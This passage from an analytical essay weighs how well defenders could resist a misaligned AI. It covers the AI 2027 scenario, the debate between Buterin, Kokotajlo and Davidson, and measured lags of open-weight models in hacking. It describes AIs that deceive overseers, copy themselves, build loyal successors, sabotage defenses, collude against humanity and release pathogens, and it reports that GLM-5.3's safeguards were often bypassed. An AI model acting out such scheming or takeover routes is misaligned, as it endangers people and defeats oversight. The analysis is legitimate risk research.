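or about 18 percent. With 50 routes it is nearly 40 percent. To bring it down to one percent with 20 routes, defenders would have to close each with a probability of about 0.9995. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how many such routes exist. An open route also isn't yet a takeover, because the AI still has to find it and succeed in using it.

The defenders' odds look much better if an attacker has to get past several barriers on the same route. If three independent layers of defense each fail one time in ten, all three fail together only one time in a thousand. In Dung and Mai's more extreme example, ten independent alignment techniques that each fail one time in ten would all fail together only one time in ten billion. But if the techniques always fail under the same conditions, using all ten is no safer than using one.

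Both calculations can apply to the same world, because an attacker can choose its route but must pass every barrier on it. The table combines them, again with invented numbers.

| Defenses on 20 independent routes | Chance that at least one route is open |
|---|---|
| Each route closed with probability 0.99 | 18% |
| Three independent layers on each route, each failing one time in ten | 2% |
| The same three layers, plus a 1% chance on each route that a shared weakness defeats them all | 20% |
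| Each route closed with probability 0.99, plus one barrier in front of all of them that fails one time in ten | 1.8% |

In the third row, a one percent chance of a shared weakness cancels nearly everything the layers achieved. The layers could easily share a weakness if aligned AI builds and runs all the defenses. Suppose one company's model writes a laboratory's software, checks its orders and watches its network. An attacker that can deceive the model gets past all three layers, even though they look separate.

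Another commenter on Barak's post thought that AIs would be far more alike than people are, because the most capable one can be copied onto most of the available computers. A reply pointed out that systems from different companies would differ more. Defenders should therefore get more protection from several developers' systems than from many copies of the best one, even if the others are somewhat worse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also warns that unexpected combinations of failures may affect several protections at once, and recommends independent backups and ways to work without AI if it becomes unsafe.

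The barrier in the last row doesn't depend on which route a misaligned AI takes. Catching the AI early, or cutting off the computers it runs on, works whether it planned to use a pathogen or a bank. This is probably the best answer to the claim that defenders must foresee every weapon. But it doesn't work against an AI that has already spread to unmonitored computers, so the argument depends heavily on the AI staying hidden.

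An imaginary case shows how layers of defense might work. A company's logistics AI passes all its alignment tests, although it secretly wants more control over its network. It starts copying itself to other machines and calls the copies backups. A separate security team notices odd traffic between warehouses, another group notices that the AI is using too much computing power, and people disconnect it before it can do more. The alignment tests fail completely, but the later layers use different evidence and do not depend on the AI's own reports.

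Some defences that work against other disasters do less against an AI takeover. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, by Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, describes three layers of defence: preventing a catastrophe, stopping it before it becomes global, and surviving it if it does. Survival helps greatly after a pandemic or a nuclear war because the survivors can rebuild. But survival and other remedies after the fact may help little once a misaligned AI is in control.

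### What people need and an AI doesn't

An AI needs electricity, computers and someone or something to maintain them, but it doesn't need breathable air or food, and it can't catch a deadly disease. A misaligned AI could therefore use weapons that would be suicidal for any human attacker, and one proposed example is poisoning the atmosphere. Everyone would then have to live in sealed buildings, at enormous expense, and most people would probably die before enough were built. The AI would lose very little if it no longer needed human workers.

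This weakens two protections that have worked reasonably well among people. Human attackers usually have a reason to hold back, because they want the land and cities they fight over to remain usable. They also have a reason to develop a defense against their own weapon, because they have to expect others to copy it. A misaligned AI may have neither reason.

For now, however, an AI that killed the workers it depends on would soon lose its power supply. One commenter made this point about biological weapons, and it's a strong one as long as people run the power stations and repair the computers. It gets weaker as aligned AI transforms the economy, because automated mines, factories and power stations would provide most of what an AI needs to operate without people. The late entrant would still have to take control of this equipment, so securing it could matter as much as protecting people against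 disease.

A biological attack can't infect aligned AIs any more than it can infect a misaligned one. In a world that depends on them, aligned AIs could keep running hospitals and power stations while most people were sick or in hiding, and they could keep fighting the attacker. The argument from human biology often leaves them out because it usually assumes that people would face a misaligned AI without AI help. But aligned AIs act on people's instructions. If an attack killed or cut off everyone with the authority to give orders, the AIs might be undamaged but still unable to act, unless someone had decided beforehand what they were allowed to do.

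### The historical record

History gives some reason to doubt that AI will greatly favor attackers. The cost of computing has fallen about ten-million-fold since the 1970s, so criminals now carry more computing power than large companies once owned. Cyberattacks are common, but they haven't brought down the internet economy. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen about a million-fold without any obvious rise in biological attacks. Between 1400 and 2013, armies went from swords and horses to tanks and aircraft, but the share of the world's population that died in war each year varied greatly with almost no long-term trend.

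One explanation is that attackers usually have to defend something as well. An army must hold the land it takes, and a gang of hackers must protect its own computers. *A theory of equilibrium in the offense-defense balance* adds an economic explanation, which is that potential victims can afford to spend more on stopping a weapon that threatens greater losses. If $10,000 worth of drones could destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the carrier's owners would pay for any defense that works and costs less than what they would otherwise lose.

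This is a good reason not to assume that a cheap weapon will keep its advantage, but it only applies if the victims have time to respond. The owners need to see the drones, or at least expect them, and then build a defense that works. They have no time to do this if a late entrant first reveals its weapon by winning with it. The theory therefore supports hardening when the lead is long, but is much less informative about what happens when the lead is short.

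The war figures are also weaker evidence than they seem. The chart people usually cite has a logarithmic scale, which can make a hundredfold change look small. The number of deaths also depends on how long people keep fighting, not just on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. In the First World War defense was very strong, and the war dragged on and killed millions. The record of attacks on the internet is weak evidence for a similar reason. If people had been unable to protect what they put online, they might have put far less of value there, and attacks would then have looked just as manageable as they do now.

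The most important reply is that a temporary advantage can be enough. Many states have conquered or destroyed their neighbors. The balance between attack and defense may have returned to normal later, but by then it was too late for the people who had lost. Long-term averages also hide how concentrated power has become. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now hold about 30 percent of the world's land, a far larger share than any four groups could have controlled in prehistory.

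The critic who made these points also argued that the worst wars have become deadlier. This is less convincing, because deaths in war vary so much that a few enormous wars can look like a trend, and the critic later came much closer to accepting this. The history of war is still evidence against confidently predicting that attackers will win. But it doesn't rule out the brief advantage a misaligned AI would need, and unlike earlier weapons, AI can act for itself after its maker has lost control.

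### When there is no clear gap

Both sides usually speak as if aligned AI will arrive first, change the world, and then face a separate late entrant. Barak doubts the stages will be so clear. He was criticizing a plan to build an AI that could do expert research, have it solve alignment, and only then use powerful AI widely. He expects no gap between these steps, because AI systems are very good at some things and poor at others, many companies and countries are developing them, and industries will adopt them at different speeds. People may recognize the arrival of AGI only afterward, as they do with recessions.

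If he is right, the lead differs from one ability to another. Aligned systems might be two years ahead in finding software flaws and a month behind in biology. When a dangerous system appeared, defenders could have excellent protection against cyberattacks and almost none against biological attacks, even though nobody would call that system later or more advanced overall.

Barak also thinks that much of the work has to begin early. Better ways of finding software flaws would not help much if devices had no secure way to receive updates. In 1996, researchers already knew of weaknesses in MD5, a method for checking that data has not changed. Practical attacks appeared in 2004, but many systems were still using it in 2020. Even if an AI discovered the right defense on its first day, it couldn't make up for the years people should have spent preparing to install it.

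Gradual change helps defenders too, because if no system is very far ahead of those before it, they can test their protections against each new generation and fix what fails. But gradual change also means their work is never finished. They have to keep enough computing power, people and legal authority committed to defense the whole time, even in years when nothing has gone wrong and the money would earn more elsewhere.

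## The AI 2027 scenario and the dispute over a six-month lead

Barak doubts that the stages will be clear enough to date, but *AI 2027* dates them. Published in April 2025 by the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, it describes month by month how superhuman AI might arrive and what might follow. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the group. The scenario has two endings, and in one a misaligned AI wipes out humanity in 2030.

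Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, responded with an essay that July. He thought the scenario gave enormous new powers to the attacker and almost none to anyone else. Kokotajlo reposted the essay as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), where commenters argued about whether one AI's six-month lead over another would decide the outcome.

### A takeover by the AI that came first

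The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain. In September 2027 its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind. OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any human, and 300,000 copies of it run at about fifty times human speed. Agent-4 is also misaligned. Researchers find signs of this, and someone leaks their memo to the press, but the committee overseeing the company votes 6–4 to keep using the model. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4 instead of the company. By the end of the year Agent-5 far surpasses people at every kind of intellectual work, and senior officials rely on its advice.

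The attack comes two and a half years later. In the meantime the AI gives good advice, lobbies skillfully and directs the construction of factories that make a million robots a month by the end of 2028. It reaches a secret understanding with China's AI, which is also misaligned. In 2029 both governments switch to a joint successor, Consensus-1, believing that it will keep the peace. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 releases a dozen quietly spreading pathogens in major cities, triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones to kill the survivors.

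The defenders in this ending never have an aligned AI of similar ability, let alone a lead, so their defeat is poor evidence about what a misaligned AI could do if it arrived after aligned ones. If aligned systems had come first, they would already be running the companies' security, advising the officials and directing the factories, which are the positions from which Agent-5 wins. A misaligned newcomer would have to take those positions from capable systems that were watching for it, and it could hardly spend two and a half years building robots in the open.

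The other ending of *AI 2027*, the slowdown ending, is closer to that situation. The committee votes to slow down, researchers catch Agent-4 lying and shut it down, and OpenBrain trains new models that reason in readable English. By mid-2028 OpenBrain has an aligned superintelligence, while China has a misaligned one that is somewhat weaker. The Chinese AI does not attempt a takeover. It privately admits to its rival that it is misaligned and offers peace in return for a share of the resources in space, most of which the American AI keeps.

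That rival also has a great power's army and industry behind it, so it has much more to bargain with than most late entrants would. This makes the outcome mildly encouraging, although Kokotajlo's group thinks the ending makes optimistic assumptions about alignment and does not recommend it as a plan.

### Buterin's reply

Buterin expects superhuman AI later than 2027, but he accepts the scenario's pace for the sake of argument. He finds the story inconsistent because its world can cure cancer and aging and upload minds by 2029, yet a year later people face a plague with roughly today's defenses. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with filters, lamps and sensors.

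He proposes protecting people from disease by cleaning the air with ventilation, filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light, and by strengthening their immune systems. Constant background testing would alert people within hours of infection and detect previously unseen genetic sequences. With the technology in the scenario, he imagines a wearable device that makes and injects a remedy on the spot. He admits that these measures don't cover mirror bacteria or mosquito-sized killer drones, though he thinks neither would give an attacker a sudden, clean victory. Partial defenses may still deter an AI that already has a powerful position to lose.

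Buterin expects defenders to win in the end on software. An attacker with sole access to a superhuman flaw-finder would find many flaws, but if everyone has one, developers can run it before they release their code. This is the favorable end of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, where defenders have found nearly every flaw. As evidence, Buterin cites a falling trend in flaws per thousand lines of code, taken from a survey compiled by an AI model. He acknowledges that most security experts are less hopeful. He expects some flaws to survive because human intentions are complicated, but not in the code that keeps people alive. That exception seems doubtful, because vital code can also depend on complicated intentions, such as the rules for who may override a hospital's drug pump.

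He would counter superhuman persuasion by giving people AIs that run on their own devices and act in their interests. An early example is Taiwan's Message Checker, an app that scans messages on the user's phone for scams and rumors. If there is no time to equip everyone, he would start with politicians, civil servants and key company staff. These AIs would work better against fraud than against what Agent-5 does in the scenario, which is mostly ordinary lobbying backed by excellent advice, because a checker might find nothing false in it.

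Buterin says that success depends on three preconditions:

- Local authorities, human or AI, run physical security, and the attacker does not control them all.
- The attacker cannot hack every country's or city's defenses at once.
- The attacker does not control information so completely that nobody wants to prepare a defense.

He thinks local control could go either way, depending on whether governments all buy from one supplier or insist on a mix of local and open-source systems.

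Kokotajlo agreed that these conditions might prevent a single decisive strike, but not that they would be enough to win the war that followed. France could have an unhackable power grid and still lose to robot armies from American and Chinese factories. This is a strong objection if the misaligned AI already runs the world's two largest economies. If the misaligned AI arrives late, the same argument favors the aligned side, which would have the factories and the armies.

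### Would it stop measles?

Buterin gives numbers for only one of his defenses. He guesses that better air would cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, that warning infected people promptly would cut it threefold, and that even a crude boost to the immune system would cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together these make

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18.

An outbreak grows only if each case infects more than one other person on average. A measles case is usually estimated to infect 12 to 18 others when nobody is immune. An 18-fold cut would reduce that to between 0.67 and 1, so the disease would die out or persist without growing. But Buterin puts the total reduction at perhaps 10- to 20-fold, and a tenfold cut would leave measles at 1.2 to 1.8, so it would still spread. His claim that the package would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles, therefore holds only near the top of his range.

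| Cut in transmission | Disease that starts at 12 | Starts at 18 | Starts at 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6-fold (testing fails) | 2.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| 10-fold | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| 18-fold | 0.67 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 20-fold | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 |

The usual range for measles is rough. In *Estimating the basic reproduction number of measles in low-and middle-income settings*, Fu, Sbarra and colleagues (2026) fitted a model to 172 blood surveys from 57 countries. Three-quarters of the estimates were below 12, but about one in eight was above 18, and the highest was 147. The two highest came from surveys before vaccination began, and estimates from surveys since 2001 were typically around 5. An 18-fold cut would be more than enough in most of these places but much too little in a few.

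Multiplying the three factors also assumes that everyone has all the protections. Suppose 95 percent of transmission happens where people are fully protected and 5 percent where they have no protection. Total transmission then falls to

0.95 / 18 + 0.05 ≈ 0.10

of its old level, and a disease that started at 15 is still at about 1.5. The last few unprotected buildings matter a great deal.

An attacker could also infect many people directly instead of relying on natural spread. If each case infects 15/18 of a person on average, each person infected in the original release leads to about five more cases before the chain dies out. An AI that infected a million people directly would therefore cause about six million cases, which would be a catastrophe but would not come close to killing everyone.

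Even the tenfold cut would slow the spread a great deal. At 15 new infections per case, one case leads to more than 750,000 new cases in the fifth round, compared with about eight at 1.5. The arithmetic therefore supports Buterin's claim about measles less well than his more modest claim that these defenses would make a quick and total victory much harder. But his three factors are guesses, and trials of such measures matter more than his calculation.

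### What six months is worth

Kokotajlo conceded to Buterin that a friendly superintelligence working with a rival company could block any particular attack and could install the countermeasures in time. But he expected power to be too concentrated by then for such a rival to exist. He also feared that aligned AIs six months behind a misaligned one would lose, because the stronger AI could think of a strategy they had missed or sabotage their defenses.

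He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader. At least one of them would still need an aligned AI, though, and he expected the alignment tax to set a company back by more than three months.

Tom Davidson, who also studies AI takeover, thought being six months behind would be fine. He argued that a takeover, like installing physical infrastructure across society, takes years, so neither side could finish in the six months before the other caught up.

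Kokotajlo and Davidson are partly talking about different things, because a six-month lead gives an AI a far larger advantage in thinking than in machinery. In *AI 2027*, the copies of Agent-5 do about a century's worth of thinking in the first half of 2028. Factories grow much more slowly. If the robot economy doubles once a year, a six-month head start makes it only about 1.4 times as large. Kokotajlo is right to worry if a century of thinking can produce an attack that needs little equipment, or a way to corrupt the defenders' systems. Davidson's answer is better if the attacker has to build an army first.

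In this exchange the aligned AI is behind. Davidson's point is less comforting when a misaligned AI is the late entrant. If filters and secure hardware take years to install, an aligned side with a six-month lead can't finish installing them either. It would have six months of extra research and perhaps 40 percent more robots, but most buildings would still be unprotected. That may be enough if the late entrant also needs years to prepare, but not if it can attack with a pathogen and a few rented laboratories. Yudkowsky doubted in the same discussion that people would even start on such defenses in advance.

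The alignment tax also shortens the lead. If a careful company would reach some level of ability nine months before a reckless one when both ignore safety, but needs four of those months to align its system, its useful lead is five months. Alignment also slows the leader in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. Agent-4 had made research 70 times as fast, but its safer replacement makes it only 20 times as fast, and OpenBrain's two-month lead is gone by December. OpenBrain gets ahead again because the US government closes the AI projects of five trailing American companies and sells it most of their computing power, which leaves it with five times as much as DeepCent.

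Davidson drew nearly the opposite lesson about mergers. If defense works as well as Buterin thinks, a world where only one laboratory solves alignment is much safer than it looks, because that laboratory's AI can protect everyone else. In that case, governments should avoid merging all the laboratories into one project. A merger may extend the leader's lead, but if the merged project's AI is misaligned, no independent AI will be left to oppose it.

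Kokotajlo also opposes relying on a single dominant AI and wants international control of the technology instead. In a short reply that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *AI #125* (2025), he called defensive technology valuable but said the most cost-effective approach was to prevent misaligned superintelligences from existing until aligned ones did. Buterin wants to slow down superintelligence too, preferably through a treaty on the most advanced hardware.

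Kokotajlo's group has since written *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario about the future it would prefer. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the United States and China agree to a verified ban on runaway self-improvement, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Larsen told Axios, in *First look* (2026), that the aim is to spread development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. That would give people years to install defenses before any superintelligence existed, aligned or misaligned.

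### Who builds the defenses

Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, pointed out a more basic problem with Buterin's plan. In *AI 2027*, nearly all new technology comes from AI, and the best AIs are all on the same side. If a filter or a vaccine would block their takeover, they can choose not to invent it or supply a version that doesn't work. More companies might not help much, since they would train their AIs in similar ways on similar data.

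Davidson thought the AIs would find this hard to hide. A company could ask its AI for the fifty most promising defenses and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had left out, that would be some evidence of sabotage, and the company could train against it. He doubted a real company would go to this much trouble.

Kokotajlo replied with an analogy to OpenAI. He said outside experts could easily list ten reforms that would keep the company from gaining too much unaccountable power, and he thought it quite plausible that it was pursuing none of them. People do not treat this as proof of bad intentions, because they disagree about what a reasonable company would do. An AI could likewise run many impressive defense projects and neglect the few that mattered.

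Lukas Finnveden, another researcher in the discussion, thought the comparison depended on who was applying the pressure. In his view, a few nonprofits could not change OpenAI much, but the US government and most of civil society together could, and a company's whole staff would have similar power over its AI. Kokotajlo agreed for the case where the company distrusted its AI, but he had been imagining a company whose leaders trusted the AI while a few employees worried about it.

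The problem largely disappears if the first AIs really are aligned, because they will try to build defenses that work. Mowshowitz thought this explained much of the disagreement. Buterin imagines one dangerous AI facing slightly weaker ones that people can trust, while in the scenario nobody has an AI worth trusting. But if people wrongly judge even one widely used system to be aligned, that system may help design the defenses, and a misaligned AI that arrives later could exploit whatever it left out.

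### Bargains between AIs

A misaligned AI that arrived late might find allies among the AIs already in use. Finnveden argued that several misaligned superintelligences, with no aligned one to oppose them, would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the gains. Giving different companies' AIs control of different military units would make this harder, but removing every opportunity to conspire would be extremely difficult as the AIs became more capable.

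Davidson asked why a misaligned AI would not side with people instead. A single AI that did so could expose all the others. Humans can also make promises through courts and contracts, whereas an AI planning a coup has already shown that it breaks rules. And an AI that gains less and less from each additional resource might settle for a small payment.

Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, replied that people could not enforce a bargain with a superintelligence or trust any tool it gave them for checking its honesty. Finnveden's doubts were more about people. He thought it less than 50 percent likely that humans would make a believable offer, even if offering AIs a large share of all future resources would prevent a takeover. Davidson came to accept that superintelligent AIs would eventually be competent enough to make useful deals, but that humans might not be.

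*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, an early 2026 sequel to *AI 2027*, explores such bargains with an aligned AI present. In its scenario, three American companies are only a month apart, and one has a mostly aligned AI. Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal it, allies with China's misaligned AI and later spreads copies of itself around the world. More than a dozen governments begin using it. Even so, the two misaligned AIs put their chance of taking over at 10 percent. They also expect the United States to use its greater computing power to leave them far behind, so they offer peace in exchange for three-quarters of space, and the aligned AI agrees.

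This is good for people on Earth, but it shows why avoiding a takeover can still mean a large loss. The weaker side gets most of the universe because it is willing to risk a war that the stronger side badly wants to avoid. A late entrant could make the same threat with far fewer resources if it had one weapon the defenders could not stop.

### What a scenario can show

*AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than a hundred people. Its writers compare the task to predicting the course of a third world war, and say that being specific made them notice questions they would otherwise have missed. For this reason, Kokotajlo asked both Buterin and Davidson to write their own scenarios. He predicted that Buterin would struggle to explain who builds the loyal AI advisers, and when, if nobody knows how until 2028 and a misaligned AI is already working against them. This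 is a fair challenge, and an essay that lists defenses can avoid answering it.

But a scenario can't establish how long a lead will last, because its writers choose the length. In *AI 2027*, AI goes from doing most of an engineer's job to surpassing everyone at everything in about a year, though the scenario allows that this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower. Depending on the speed, being six months behind could be a minor handicap or a hopeless one. At the scenario's speed, a rival six months behind has half of the transition left when the leader finishes. At a fifth of the speed, the transition takes five years and the rival has a tenth of it left. At five times the speed, it takes about ten weeks, and the leader finishes before the rival starts.

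Agreement between the two scenarios is weak evidence too. Both the sequel and the slowdown ending finish with a treaty that a new AI enforces, but the sequel's author says he borrowed that idea from *AI 2027* after two other endings ran into problems. In his commentary for the AI Futures Project, he adds that the deal could just as plausibly have collapsed into a world war. He had it hold largely because that was easier to model.

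## How long a lead lasts and how much capability it is worth

Testers can measure one real lead, that of closed AI models over open-weight ones, rather than choosing its length as a scenario's writers can. The most capable models have usually been *closed*, which means that the developer keeps the parameters private and people can use the model only through a service the developer controls. Open-weight models of similar ability follow some months later, and anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards. This delay is only a rough proxy for lead time, because a closed model may not be aligned and most people who download an open one don't want to attack anybody.

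### Four to seven months

The best measurements of this delay concern hacking. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It covers two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and V4-Pro from DeepSeek. For each, AISI looked for a closed model that had done about equally well, then counted the months between the two release dates.

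The first test consisted of 70 short problems in finding and exploiting flaws, attacking websites, breaking encryption and working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen suit a technical person who knows little about security, 25 suit someone with one to three years' experience, 19 need three to ten years and eight need more than ten. Each model got five attempts per problem, of up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) each. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

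The second test, "The Last Ones", was a *cyber range*, a simulated computer network. It imitates a company with about 20 machines, and an attacker has to complete 32 steps in order. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking even when it was new.

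AISI concluded that open-weight models trail by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. It considers the network result weaker evidence because it has few such networks and because a model that stalls may lack either hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long plan. The networks also have no active defenders, and setting off alarms carries no penalty. AISI made no special effort to elicit the open models' best performance, so it probably underestimates them slightly. It also warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities.

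The followers were also cheaper. On problems that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per problem and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28. These figures are based on the developers' advertised prices, and the real cost of the computing may differ.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate the price should fall 2.4-fold in four months, which almost exactly matches the price difference between Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2. Some prices have fallen much faster. The cost of scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

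Falling prices matter most after the lead has ended. If an attack needs $100,000 worth of AI work when an uncontrolled model can first carry it out, the same work costs about $7,700 a year later and $600 the year after that. The first late entrant may therefore need a rich backer, but later ones won't. Defenders who are slightly late still gain by finishing their defenses, because they will face far more attackers later.

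### Since Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete, working attacks by itself, and gave it only to selected defenders. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index and puts Mythos about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead of the trend.

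On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) forecast that many other companies would have models of this class within six to 12 months (December 2026 to June 2027) and might release them without safeguards. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind the old trend, and Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of it, they should catch up with Mythos Preview 11 to 14 months after April, between March and June 2027. But AISI said the lag it measured does not predict whether open models will repeat the latest jumps.

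The first follower seemed to support the slower forecast. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on July 16, and AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it together. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found in preliminary tests that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the network in one of ten attempts.

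Kimi K3 was further behind at building attacks from known flaws. The testers used 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The leading American models turned an average of 20 of them into attacks that let the attacker run any code, the worst outcome for a victim. Kimi K3 did this with none. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, compared with 76.2 percent for the top American models, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

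Another test suggested a shorter lag between closed and open-weight models. Irregular, an AI security firm, reported in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to complete one of the firm's multi-stage attack scenarios. Every publicly tested model had failed all of these scenarios at the end of 2025, and closed models began to succeed only in early 2026.

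Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company decided to hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, because it thought the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, still got past the safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time with simple techniques.

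Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, wrote that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview had now arrived. Other testers also rated GLM-5.3 highly. It completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, the best result the firm has recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

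If GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview, the lead lasted about five months, less than the shortest time in Anthropic's forecast. Epoch AI's index suggests that GLM-5.3 doesn't match Mythos Preview. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August gives January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

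The two findings are compatible if GLM-5.3 can do the same kind of hacking as Mythos Preview, but less reliably or against easier targets. A hospital with old software would then have lost its lead already, while a well-defended browser might still have some months left. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has a commercial reason to stress the dangers of Z.ai's free model, although CAISI has also rated GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

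A developer can also lengthen the lead on purpose. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot said in October it had reduced the hacking ability of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, before publishing the weights. The time gained depends on how easily someone who downloads the model can train the ability back in, and on whether every other developer also reduces it in their models.

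Withholding the strongest closed models may also help preserve a lead. The Decoder, a news site, suggested that *distillation* (training a model on a stronger model's answers) might explain why Kimi K3 trails by so much. A follower that relies on distillation has little to copy when the leader shares its best model only with selected defenders.

### Why the estimates differ

The lag depends on which ability is measured and how. Like AISI, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) finds that the model hacks about as well as Opus 4.6 from February 2026, but it finds the model's overall ability comparable to that of GPT-5.2 from December 2025, which puts it two months further behind in general ability than in hacking. Epoch AI finds that the leading open models have lagged by an average of four months in general ability since January 2026, slightly more than its earlier estimate of three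 months. Lyptus Research tested hacking separately on 291 tasks and found open models about 5.7 months behind, according to The Decoder.

| Measurement | Ability | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Lyptus Research | Hacking | 5.7 months |
| Barry, GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
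| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | General | 4 months on average |

Barry's figure is more recent than AISI's and no lower, so the table gives little reason to think the lag in hacking is still shrinking.

Hacking combines several skills. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was a clear advance in exploiting flaws, but earlier models were already very good at finding them. A startup called AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognize several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. The lead in finding flaws may therefore have been close to zero while the lead in exploiting them was several months. This is better for defenders than the reverse, because they need to find and fix flaws, while attackers need working exploits.

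*How far behind are open models?* notes that the first model to pass a threshold is often one that got lucky on the test. Benchmarks usually include more closed models than open ones, so closed models have more chances to get lucky, which can make their lead look longer than it is.

The other problem is that AISI measured the lag backward. It took an open model from June and checked how old the closed model that matched it was. Defenders need to know how long open models will take to match today's best closed model, which nobody can measure until it happens. After an unusually large jump at the frontier, the backward-looking figure can stay at four months for a while, even though open models will take much longer to match the new frontier model.

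### Turning months into a ratio

How much stronger the leader is depends on both its lead in months and how fast ability is growing. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures ability by *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given reliability. For example, Sonnet 4.5 succeeds 80 percent of the time at hacking tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes, when allowed 2.5 million tokens.

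In February 2026 AISI estimated that this time horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from its estimate of eight months the previous November. The newer figure stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any single model is left out, but AISI had six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and for most tasks it relied on estimates of how long humans take instead of timing them. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since exceeded both trends. METR, a nonprofit that runs similar tests on mostly software tasks, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that time horizons on its tasks double about every 3.6 months.

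If ability doubles every d months, a leader that is g months ahead is stronger by a factor of

R = 2^(g/d).

| Doubling time | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months (AISI, November 2025) | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 4.7 months (AISI, February 2026) | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 3.6 months (METR, November 2026) | 2.2 | 3.8 |

With the 4.7-month figure, the closed models can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the open ones can.

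A shorter lag need not mean a smaller difference in ability. In 2025 the lag was six to ten months, which is a factor of 1.7 to 2.4 at AISI's estimated doubling time of eight months. The present factor is no smaller, so defenders may have lost about a third of their preparation time without the followers getting any closer in ability. But the newer doubling time also covers 2025, and applying it to that year gives a factor of 2.4 to 4.4, which would mean the followers have caught up somewhat. The measurements aren't precise enough to tell whether they have.

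Spending more on running a model can also make up for a factor of two or three. In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when it could use ten million tokens instead of two million. Five times the spending therefore gave a 3.4-fold increase, more than most of the lags in the table are worth. A late entrant with a cheap model and plenty of stolen money could do the same. But the leader can spend more too, and spending doesn't always help a model that is stuck. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 through the first 11 steps of AISI's network and then stalled.

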